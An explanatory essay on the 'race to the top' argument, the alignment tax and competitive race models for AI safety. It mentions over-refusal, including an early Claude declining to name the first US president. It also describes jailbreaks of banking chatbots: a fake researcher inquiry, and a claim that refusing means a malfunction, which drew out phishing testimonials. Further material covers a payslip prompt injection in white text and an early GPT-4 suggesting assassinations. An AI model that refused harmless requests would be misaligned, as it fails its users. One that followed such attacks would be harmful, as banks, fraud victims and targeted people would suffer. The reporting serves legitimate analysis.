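# Does AI safety work also make better products? The race-to-the-top argument and its critics

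## The argument and the terms it depends on

Companies that build large AI models spend part of their money and time on safety work, which is the research, training, safeguards and company practices meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Some developers argue that much of this work also improves the product, so rivals will copy whichever company does it best. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, popularized this argument as the "race to the top". In the opposite, a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because the others might.

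Suppose a bank puts a language model on its website to answer customers. The bank instructs the model to explain fees and loan terms, keep the credit-scoring rules private and pass disputes to a person. Some customers will try to talk the model out of those instructions, and if they succeed, a fraud ring can learn the scoring rules it needs to get around. Banks are already trying such systems. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a generative AI trial that the regulator set up, with customer experience as one of its three areas. The Hong Kong government (2024) listed ten participating banks and included a banking chatbot among the example uses.

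Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, set up 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large providers as bank assistants and ran automated attacks on them. The attacks worked on every model, with success rates from 1% to over 64%. One prompt, written as a researcher's inquiry, extracted the exact weights that the scoring logic gave to payment history and account mix. Some models said they could not help and then disclosed the material anyway. Leal works for TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company with a commercial interest in banks' worries, so the differences between the models matter more than the alarming headline.

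Safety researchers also care about steerability, which is how reliably the developer, the customer or the user can direct a model's behaviour. If a patient stranger can argue a model out of a bank's rules, another may also be able to argue it out of a rule against helping to build a weapon.

### Four steps

Extended from the bank to the whole industry, the race-to-the-top argument has four steps:

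1. The safety work improves the product.
2. Customers reward the improvement.
3. Rivals copy it.
4. What they copy covers the serious risks.

A person can accept any of these steps and reject the next. The second edition of the TELUS Digital benchmark, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, covered 34 models from 10 providers. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on ten of the models, five of which were Claude models. But on most of the models popular with businesses, attacks succeeded well over 40% of the time, according to TELUS Digital. If that is right, many buyers passed over a far more resistant product, perhaps because of price or speed, or because nobody ran the test. The argument's second step would then fail even though the first held.

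Customers might instead reward the resistant model handsomely, but its rivals might still not copy it. The method may be secret, or a price cut may win back the same banks more easily.

Copying can also leave out the most important safety work. Every vendor could end up with a model that keeps a bank's secrets while none of them checks whether the model can help design a pathogen. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a safety improvement leads to a worse outcome than no improvement. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn its developer $100 million and benefit no one else, and the developer would bear a tenth of any damage. If the expected damage is $2 billion, the developer's share is $200 million, so it holds the model back. If safety work then cuts the expected damage to $500 million, the developer's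 share falls to $50 million and the release becomes profitable. Releasing the model would leave society $400 million worse off than it would have been without the safety work. Guest and his co-authors look outside the market for a remedy, such as a regulator with the power to block a deployment.

### Three kinds of safety work

Whether the fourth step holds depends on which safety work the market rewards. That in turn depends on who benefits from the work and who pays for it.

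Product safety serves the paying customer directly. One example is training a model to follow instructions, and much of that training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers showed crowdworkers two responses at each stage of a conversation and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers trained a preference model to predict those choices, then used its scores as the reward in training the assistant, which moved the assistant towards answers people prefer.

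Resistance to prompt injection is another example of product safety. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, to make it act against whoever it works for. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* lists websites, PDFs and emails as hiding places. A model that reads loan applications for a bank might receive a payslip with a line of white text telling it to approve the loan. The bank would lose the money, so it has good reason to pay for the defence. The developer pays first and can hope to recover the cost in the price.

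Misuse safeguards, such as refusals, stop users from getting harmful help. To get past them, a user needs a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output it was trained or configured to refuse. In one jailbreak, Leal told the model that declining would indicate a system malfunction, and the model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated customer testimonials that would be useful in a phishing campaign.

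Because trained refusals leave such gaps, developers can add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block or reroute whatever they flag as dangerous. CXM's *Enterprise AI Has a Security Problem That a Single Test Cannot Solve* similarly recommends that companies deploying models check the user's message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Such screening uses computing time on harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

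Misuse safeguards mainly benefit the potential victims of misuse, though they also help the developer's reputation. They inconvenience honest users, who may get slower answers and who encounter over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

The bank does not fit neatly into this division. Leal classifies the attacks as prompt injection, but by the stricter usage they are jailbreaks, because they come from the user rather than from a document. Resistance to them is still product safety for the bank, which pays for the model and is harmed when it fails. By contrast, a private subscriber to a chatbot is both the customer and the user, and gains little from a model that resists his own attacks.

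Public-risk measures mainly benefit outsiders. A developer may test whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It may also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without the safeguards. The developer pays for both measures, and customers may have to wait for the model if a test result is bad. Guarding the weights has some private value because they are the company's property, but a test that keeps a profitable model off the market has much less private value. Guest and colleagues suspect that developers capture much of the value of their systems without bearing an equal share of the catastrophic risk, but say they have not tried to measure the imbalance.

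### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the usual name for the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safe rather than leave it unsafe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, popularised the term. In the Alignment Forum's entry on it, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the only options are an unsafe system or none.

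Christiano distinguishes paying the alignment tax, where companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is safe, from reducing it by finding methods cheap enough that developers will be willing to use them. The race-to-the-top argument relies on reducing the tax. Its boldest form requires a negative tax, meaning that a safety method makes a system more capable or cheaper than it would otherwise be. A purely selfish company would adopt such a method. If the tax stays positive, the argument needs customers who will cover it. Measures against public risks often don't make a system more capable or cheaper, and often lack customers who will pay for them, so somebody has to be willing to pay or a government has to make everyone pay.

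How large the tax is depends on what one counts. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three taxes around the turn of 2023, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model, and the simplest way to measure it is a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has the formula

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

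where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it, and $\Phi$ the score on a general set of tests, $D_{\text{eval}}$. A model that drops from 80 points to 77 has paid a tax of three points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

Leike preferred to convert the lost points into a running cost, because that translates into money. The cost is the extra computing the model would need each time it answers to recover the lost performance. If the safer model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the three extra answers gives 30%.

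The development tax is the engineering effort: researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The last tax is delay. OpenAI spent about nine months on alignment training for GPT-3, and Leike thought three months would be enough once the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models will at some point need new methods.

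A method can do well on one count and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and gives the example of training the most advanced systems to have human values. The author expects these systems to perform very well and cost little more, but to arrive late.

Writers also use "tax" to mean different burdens of safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it for the computing and time that slow development down. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses it for the difficulty of implementing a method plus the general capability lost, and advises inventors of safety methods to keep both low so that developers are more likely to adopt them. A company could truthfully report a negligible tax in the second sense even if safety work had delayed its development by four months.

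Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, adds that a fair comparison requires measuring the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target, and separately measuring the effort needed to reach it. Without a fixed target, the easiest way to get a low tax is to do very little safety work. Canale also treats each risk separately because, as models get larger, the burden of correcting false answers may grow quite differently from the burden of preventing jailbreaks.

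### Where alignment and capability overlap

Capability is how well a model performs the tasks people want done. On one common meaning of "alignment", the first step of the argument, that alignment improves the product, is true by definition and so isn't an empirical claim. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call this meaning task reliability: a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. A translation model that makes fewer mistakes is therefore better aligned, and any gain in capability on a task somebody wants done is also a gain in alignment.

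Christiano separates alignment from competence by using "aligned" only to describe what a system is trying to do. An assistant that means well but knows little counts as aligned. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it better aligned.

The overlap shrinks further once alignment includes the interests of people other than the user. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless, but acknowledged that helping the user will conflict with not harming others when the user wants help with something harmful. This conflict appeared in Anthropic's 2022 RLHF experiments, where testers found it far easier to provoke harmful responses from models trained only to be helpful than from models also trained to be harmless.

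OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with RLHF to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest and colleagues relay the account of a tester who posed to the early version as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and gave names and reasons. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it was better aligned than the model OpenAI sold, in the sense of doing what its user asks.

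Safety researchers can also disagree about whether an improvement counts as safety work. Customers want models that invent fewer facts, and so do researchers who worry about misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that researchers who worry about an AI system escaping human control may object, because the same improvement makes the system more competent, and a more competent system with bad aims could scheme more effectively against its overseers.

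The two properties also require different evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts capability research, which has to show what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do. A bank can watch a model answer a thousand routine questions in an afternoon, but to learn whether a customer could persuade the model to ignore its instructions, the bank has to attack it. Most such tests miss failures specific to regulated finance, according to *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, because a harmful request there can come with a plausible legal or professional reason. Guest and his co-authors expect the same difficulty across the industry, where developers and outsiders may find it easier to see that a system has become more useful than that its large-scale risks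 have fallen.

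## The case that safety sells and rivals copy it

Anthropic published the core of the argument in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, when it had recently begun to deploy Claude. The company sorted its research into three areas. "Capabilities" research makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods have really worked and looks for holes in them.

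Anthropic wrote that alignment capabilities are often economically valuable, and that demonstrating this might give other developers a reason to invest more in safety. But it cautioned that some alignment methods might be too inefficient to earn anything, or might become useful only once models were more capable.

Some people doubted that RLHF was "really" safety research because it generates so much economic value. Anthropic responded that it believed RLHF was safety research, because constitutional AI and other later safety methods would have been impossible without it. If Anthropic is right, safety work can also make money, and rivals may adopt it for that reason.

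The essay did not explain how rivals would come to adopt safety work. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, objected that it never discusses whether or why other labs would pay attention to published safety work. He was also troubled that it left out the incentives pushing Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to go faster. The founders have since explained, mostly in interviews, why they expect other companies to follow them.

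### Why a business would pay for safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company started with no idea how it would make money. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports that the company soon found what Amodei calls "synergies" between its safety work and the models that businesses wanted to buy. Safety researchers and companies about to offer a model to their own customers both want to know whether it will stick to human instructions. Kate Jensen, formerly Anthropic's head of sales, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they asked.

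Amodei also thinks that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. He says consumer companies tend to end up making money from their users' attention through advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. He expects this to lead to "AI slop" and chatbots designed as "AI girlfriends". He doesn't object to such products in principle, but he doubts that these incentives lead to good versions of them. A company that pays for a model to review its contracts, by contrast, wants a correct, finished review and doesn't want its lawyers hooked on chatting with the model.

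Anthropic runs no advertisements in Claude. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said this is partly because people's conversations with AI are so personal, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026).

This part of the case doesn't depend on good intentions. OpenAI told Kahn that it had more than a million business customers, so it should feel the same pressure from them, whatever other incentives its consumer products create. But this pressure only pushes a developer to do what its customers want, and a law firm that wants accurate contract reviews has little reason to pay for measures that reduce risks to the public.

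In Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), Daniela Amodei said that large companies had been among Anthropic's earliest adopters, which surprised her because they usually wait before buying new technology. She named insurance, healthcare and legal services as industries that value reliability, and said customers' most common request about model quality was to reduce the hallucination rate to zero. An insurer whose assistant invents a policy term, for example, may have to honour it or apologise for it. Amodei also claimed that Claude had the lowest hallucination rate on the market at the time, though she had a commercial interest in saying so.

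Customers can reward reliability only if they can recognise it. In WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (December 2025), Amodei compared Anthropic's publishing of its models' failures to a carmaker releasing crash tests. The footage is unpleasant to watch, but a buyer who learns that the carmaker then fixed the fault may trust the car more. She also suggested that Anthropic was setting something like a minimum safety standard through its products. She expects that a company that has built its daily work around a model that rarely invents facts will see little reason to switch to one that invents them more often.

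The crash-test comparison works best when buyers can see results from different manufacturers side by side. AI developers often design their own safety tests and choose which results to publish, whereas carmakers don't all do this with crash tests. Publishing failures can also frighten people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety-first positioning had reassured corporate buyers, but suggested that Dario Amodei's constant talk about the risks of AI "might be part of the problem".

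Kahn thinks Claude has won business customers largely by doing better than its rivals at the tasks those customers care about, above all coding. Safety work may account for some of that performance, but a company that buys Claude because it writes good code hasn't necessarily paid for safety.

### How a practice spreads

Dario Amodei gave his fullest account of rivals copying safety work in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called the race to the top Anthropic's "theory of change", meaning pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example.

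Suppose one developer finds a training method that makes its banking assistants much harder to talk out of their instructions, and banks move their business to it. A rival that is losing accounts reads about the method in a published paper and adopts it. The inventor then loses its advantage, but the method survives because any developer that dropped it would lose banks. To get ahead again, the inventor has to come up with something else.

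Amodei told Fridman that copying takes away Anthropic's competitive advantage, but he accepts this because it is good for the wider system. He would count it as a success if another company copied a good practice and won because of it. The winner doesn't matter in a race to the bottom, since everybody loses, and he said it also doesn't matter who wins "as long as everyone is copying everyone else's good practices".

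Amodei also gives reasons besides customer demand for companies to copy a rival's safety practices. Some do it because the practice inspires them, he said, and others because they don't want to look less responsible than a competitor. He also points to recruitment. When new employees tell him that Anthropic's interpretability research drew them there, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Soon, he says, those companies have interpretability teams too.

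These other pressures could spread safety work that no customer would pay for, so they matter to the argument's fourth step, the claim that what rivals copy covers the serious risks. They could also spread safety work that is only for show, because a company that fears looking irresponsible may do just enough to avoid it. Amodei said he wanted companies to compete on substance, and he trusted researchers, who choose where to work, to tell the difference, but few people outside those companies can see enough to judge.

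Anthropic's other founders put more weight on commercial success. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded with its co-founders, one of them says that "markets are pragmatic", so the more successful the company becomes, the more reason others have to copy whatever made it successful. If safety work contributed to that success, they will copy it too. The founders compare this to inventing the seat belt and letting every other carmaker have it.

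This is also their answer when people ask why a company so worried about AI builds it. A developer that refused to compete, or competed badly, would not show that a company can be both safe and successful. One co-founder argues that if a careful company fails nobly, people who care less about safety will make the important decisions. Dario Amodei also gives a scientific reason in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. He says that finding out what the dangers of AI are requires building and studying powerful systems.

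The founders describe the plan as a bet, and one of them says that things could go wrong. For the bet to work, Anthropic has to stay near the frontier, where its success may push rivals to move faster. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023 and gave the first version of Claude as an example of how it had handled it. The company trained that model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Customers had not asked for the delay, and the race-to-the-top argument does not explain why a company would choose one.

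### What the founders' examples are meant to show

Constitutional AI is their example of a safety method that improves the product. Developers write a set of principles, the model compares its own behaviour with them, and those comparisons provide a target for training. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford eCorner that RLHF had changed some of the models' behaviour, but that subtler tendencies were much harder to train out one case at a time.

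One speaker in the Anthropic conversation said early versions of the method were complicated. The researchers simplified it until it relied mostly on models being good at multiple-choice exams. They gave the model a prompt telling it what to look for and let it judge. They drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and other documents for the principles.

If training with a constitution works as described, the developer needs less human feedback and the customer gets a more predictable model. Kahn credits it with some of Claude's better performance. But he also describes other ways Anthropic makes Claude secure: it removes some dangerous material from the training data, runs safeguard classifiers and employs people to attack its models. So Claude's record with customers can't show how much the constitution contributed.

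Training a model to be harmless doesn't always please customers. Daniela Amodei recalled that an early Claude, asked who the first president of the United States was, would say that it couldn't answer, express concern for the user's wellbeing and link to a harm-prevention website. She was exaggerating for comic effect, but the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was real, and Anthropic had to balance the two before it had a product to sell.

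Dario Amodei cites interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as an example of safety work that rivals copied. Anthropic put Chris Olah, a co-founder and pioneer of the field, in charge of one of its first teams and published the results. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the work had no commercial application for three or four years, and that in 2024 it still had none beyond some early trials. Other companies started interpretability teams anyway.

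If Amodei is right about why rivals hired interpretability teams, the example supports the argument's third step, that rivals copy, but not its second, that customers reward the improvement. It suggests that concerns about reputation and recruitment can lead rivals to copy some safety work even without customer demand. Those concerns may not be strong enough to make them copy all of it, because an interpretability team costs little compared with a frontier training run, and a company can hire one without delaying any product.

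Customers may eventually want interpretability because it could make models easier to steer. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers found a direction inside Claude's network that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it. The altered model then steered every conversation to the bridge. Amodei called its public release "kind of half a joke", but a bank might pay for the same kind of control over whether a model reveals the bank's credit-scoring rules.

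Red teams would be the most important example if the founders are right about them. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous capabilities, which makes its work a public-risk measure. In the Anthropic conversation, one co-founder says other companies cloned the team "almost immediately", and welcomes this because every developer should test for the most frightening security risks. If customers and reputation can spread this kind of testing, the race to the top reaches some of the most important risks.

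However, the founders name no companies or dates. A rival that sets up a similar team a few months later may have already been planning it, especially when researchers across the industry worry about the same dangers.

They make a similar claim about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its frontier safety framework, which they say other leading companies matched within months. The policy's history complicates this a little. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022 and decided that a third party should develop it, because companies would be less likely to adopt a policy that came from a competitor. Christiano then designed it. The seat-belt comparison leaves out this reluctance to adopt a rival's rules, which companies may feel even when they readily copy its techniques.

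### What Anthropic's founders leave to governments

Dario Amodei still didn't think the market would be enough. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview in which he said that it doesn't matter who wins, he said he didn't think people could trust AI companies to keep to their voluntary plans on their own. He thought somebody should be watching them, including Anthropic.

Amodei wanted a uniform standard that everyone had to follow, because he thought nearly every company had to copy safety practices for them to work. With some dangers, he said, it doesn't help if three out of five companies are safe and the other two are not. If one developer releases a model that helps people make a biological weapon, the caution of the other four does not protect the victims. Seat belts are different, because a carmaker that fits them protects its own passengers whatever other carmakers do.

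He wanted regulation to be "surgical", aimed at the most serious risks and practical to comply with. He argued that badly designed rules would make companies hire lawyers and run tests for things that were plainly harmless, and that after six months of this the industry would turn against regulation for good. In late 2024 he said he would be worried if nothing had been done by the end of 2025.

He later repeated his support for regulation in an interview reported by Fortune. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation.

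Daniela Amodei takes much the same position. She said at Stanford eCorner that no single company should decide what happens with AI, and she spoke of rules beyond the corporate level. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its legal form. She said that shareholders of an ordinary company might sue over lost revenue if it decided that a model, "Claude 7" in her example, was not safe enough to release, and that the public benefit form gives Anthropic some protection. Anthropic would have little need for that protection if safety decisions never reduced revenue.

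By 2026 she was describing a conflict between safety and revenue. In a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026), she said the two had been "100% in alignment" until fairly recently, because businesses are averse to risk and don't want unpredictable models. But models had since become capable so quickly that the tension was now about time. Because of its Mythos-class model's potential for cyber warfare, Anthropic was delaying general release until it was confident that the necessary software patches were in place. Customers told the company that they believed in cyber defence but really wanted the model.

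In this case the customers were pushing against the safety measure. Daniela Amodei said Anthropic came back to its mission when it refused them, so she attributed the delay to the company's values rather than the market. Her general claim that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" still applies to safety work that makes a product reliable, but not to withholding a finished product.

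### OpenAI, AE Studio and Yann LeCun

People outside Anthropic have made related arguments, though they usually focus less on rivals copying safety work. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that treating them separately is a false dichotomy. He said OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

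That is nearly the race-to-the-top argument in reverse. Anthropic's founders say that safety work makes a better product, while Altman was saying that a better model makes for better safety work. The two claims are compatible, and Anthropic's founders hold both. One of them says in the Anthropic conversation that they scaled up language models partly because the earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. But Altman's claim gives a company a reason to build more capable models without settling how much of that capability it will use for safety. He added that safety progress needed to grow relative to capability progress. He also called for independent audits before releases, and thought that the leading developers might eventually have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. He didn't suggest that customers would bring about any of this.

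AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argues in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that some alignment methods improve a model's performance instead of reducing it. Its leading example is RLHF. Raw language models often continued a user's text in useless ways, and RLHF helped turn them into assistants that people would pay for.

AE Studio compares this with clean energy. People once assumed that cutting pollution meant paying more for power. As solar panels became cheaper, people who didn't care about the climate began installing them to save money. AE Studio expects companies to adopt safety methods with a negative tax for the same reason.

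The comparison with solar power is a good one, partly because it also shows the argument's limits. Solar power was expensive for decades, and governments subsidised it heavily before it could compete on price. Safety methods might need similar support before they become profitable. Cheap solar power also didn't close existing coal plants. AE Studio's case is a reason to look for methods with a negative tax, but one successful method doesn't show that every important safety problem has such a solution.

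Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest of all these people to trusting ordinary engineering and competition. He thinks that making AI safe is part of making it work, so he sees little sense in treating safety as a separate cost. He has compared AI to the jet engine. An engine that exploded was a bad engine, and engineers made jets reliable through years of refinement. LeCun expects developers to improve AI systems in the same way. He opposes regulating research and development, though he accepts rules for products.

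His argument is strongest for failures that ruin the product. An assistant that ignores its instructions is unsafe and doesn't work, so its developer has two reasons to fix it. The argument is much weaker for misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions is doing what that user wants. Jet engines also had regulators, who required manufacturers to prove an engine was safe before it carried passengers.

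### The self-driving comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, an industry where AI has already hurt people and a company's safety record has helped decide whether it survived. The example is useful because it tests the claim that unsafe companies lose, and doesn't rely on a developer's account of why its customers are happy.

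The history of self-driving cars fits this argument well. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing, so cutting corners to catch up with it would have been a bad strategy.

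State governments punished these companies too. Arizona barred Uber from testing on its roads after the death, and California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident. Without those decisions, both companies might have lost some riders and carried on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the commercial reward for safety to vary by industry, and they want regulators to deal with the industries where it is weak.

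Self-driving cars also fail in ways that are easy to see, and after a crash investigators can usually establish which company's software was driving. But if a chatbot gives a fraudster a better script, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one, so the developer may lose no customers.

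## The case that safety is a cost competitors avoid

The fraudster pays the developer for its model, but the loss falls on the victim of that fraud, who has no part in the sale and whom neither of them compensates. Economists call such a loss a negative externality. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing it, because they pay for the prevention while other people get most of the benefit.

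*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers will pay for good brakes, but faulty ones also endanger pedestrians, who pay Volkswagen nothing. AI can also harm people who aren't its customers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant. Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might want regulation because safeguards against misuse can cost more than they bring in if nobody can hold the company liable and no rule requires them.

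A company without competitors would have this problem too. Competition adds a second reason to neglect safety, one that can affect even a developer that would lose everything in a disaster.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out this second reason in a short mathematical model that economists still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety precautions $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is

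$$\text{score} = c - s$$

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, so only the winner's precautions matter in the end.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e = 0$, a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

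Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than losing is worth $se$ to it. But with $n$ teams it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the cost:

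$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. A high $\mu$ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Extra teams make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

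Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$ and enmity at its maximum, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has to gamble on safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

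This model includes no one outside the competing teams. In a disaster, every team loses everything it could have gained, yet the teams still cut their precautions, so making a developer share in the harm doesn't by itself stop a race.

The race-to-the-top argument denies that precautions lower a team's score. If they raised it, every team would choose full safety, because that would make it more likely both to win and to succeed, and the number of rivals would no longer matter. RLHF may well have raised the score of the first chatbots, but holding back a finished model for four months does not raise a team's score.

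Even when safety work speeds a developer up, competition can still push the developer to spend the money on other work that would speed it up more. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that their argument needs only this weaker assumption, that other work would bring a larger gain. For example, a researcher whose safety training makes an assistant slightly better might still be reassigned if she could make it much better by working on its coding.

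### Do rivals have to race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a race of this kind in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

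The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found, most clearly, that players were much more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

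These later findings are exploratory, and the 338 people in that analysis were not running companies. Players also had no way to win customers by being careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game, notes that the unsafe choice pays more in every round, whatever the rival does. Because safety is a cost by design in this game, the experiment can suggest how people behave under that condition but can't test whether companies face it.

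Fear of disaster can restrain both competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the firms might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

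This result is more hopeful than Armstrong's, and it doesn't depend on customers or a regulator. But the firms slow down only to protect their own profits, so a disaster that killed many outsiders and left both firms in business would not give them that reason to slow down.

The two models also differ on whether firms are more careful when they can see each other's progress. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut those precautions. If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms speeds up, the other can do the same, and the threat of that response helps keep both slow. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a bigger lead before the rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies release systems repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they also keep their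 newest systems to themselves for a while.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from labs ignoring the risk they impose on others and how much from the contest to win. In the model, three labs have AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and are developing it into AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but stresses that the numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real risk.

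| What drives the three labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both the contest and the externality | 75% |
| The contest alone | 33% |
| The externality alone | 12% |
| Neither, because one rule sets a common pace | 6% |

The race for the prize and labs' tendency to discount the danger they create each do much less damage without the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize. Fining labs for the harm they cause and making the prize less dependent on speed would therefore each help more than one might expect, at least in the model.

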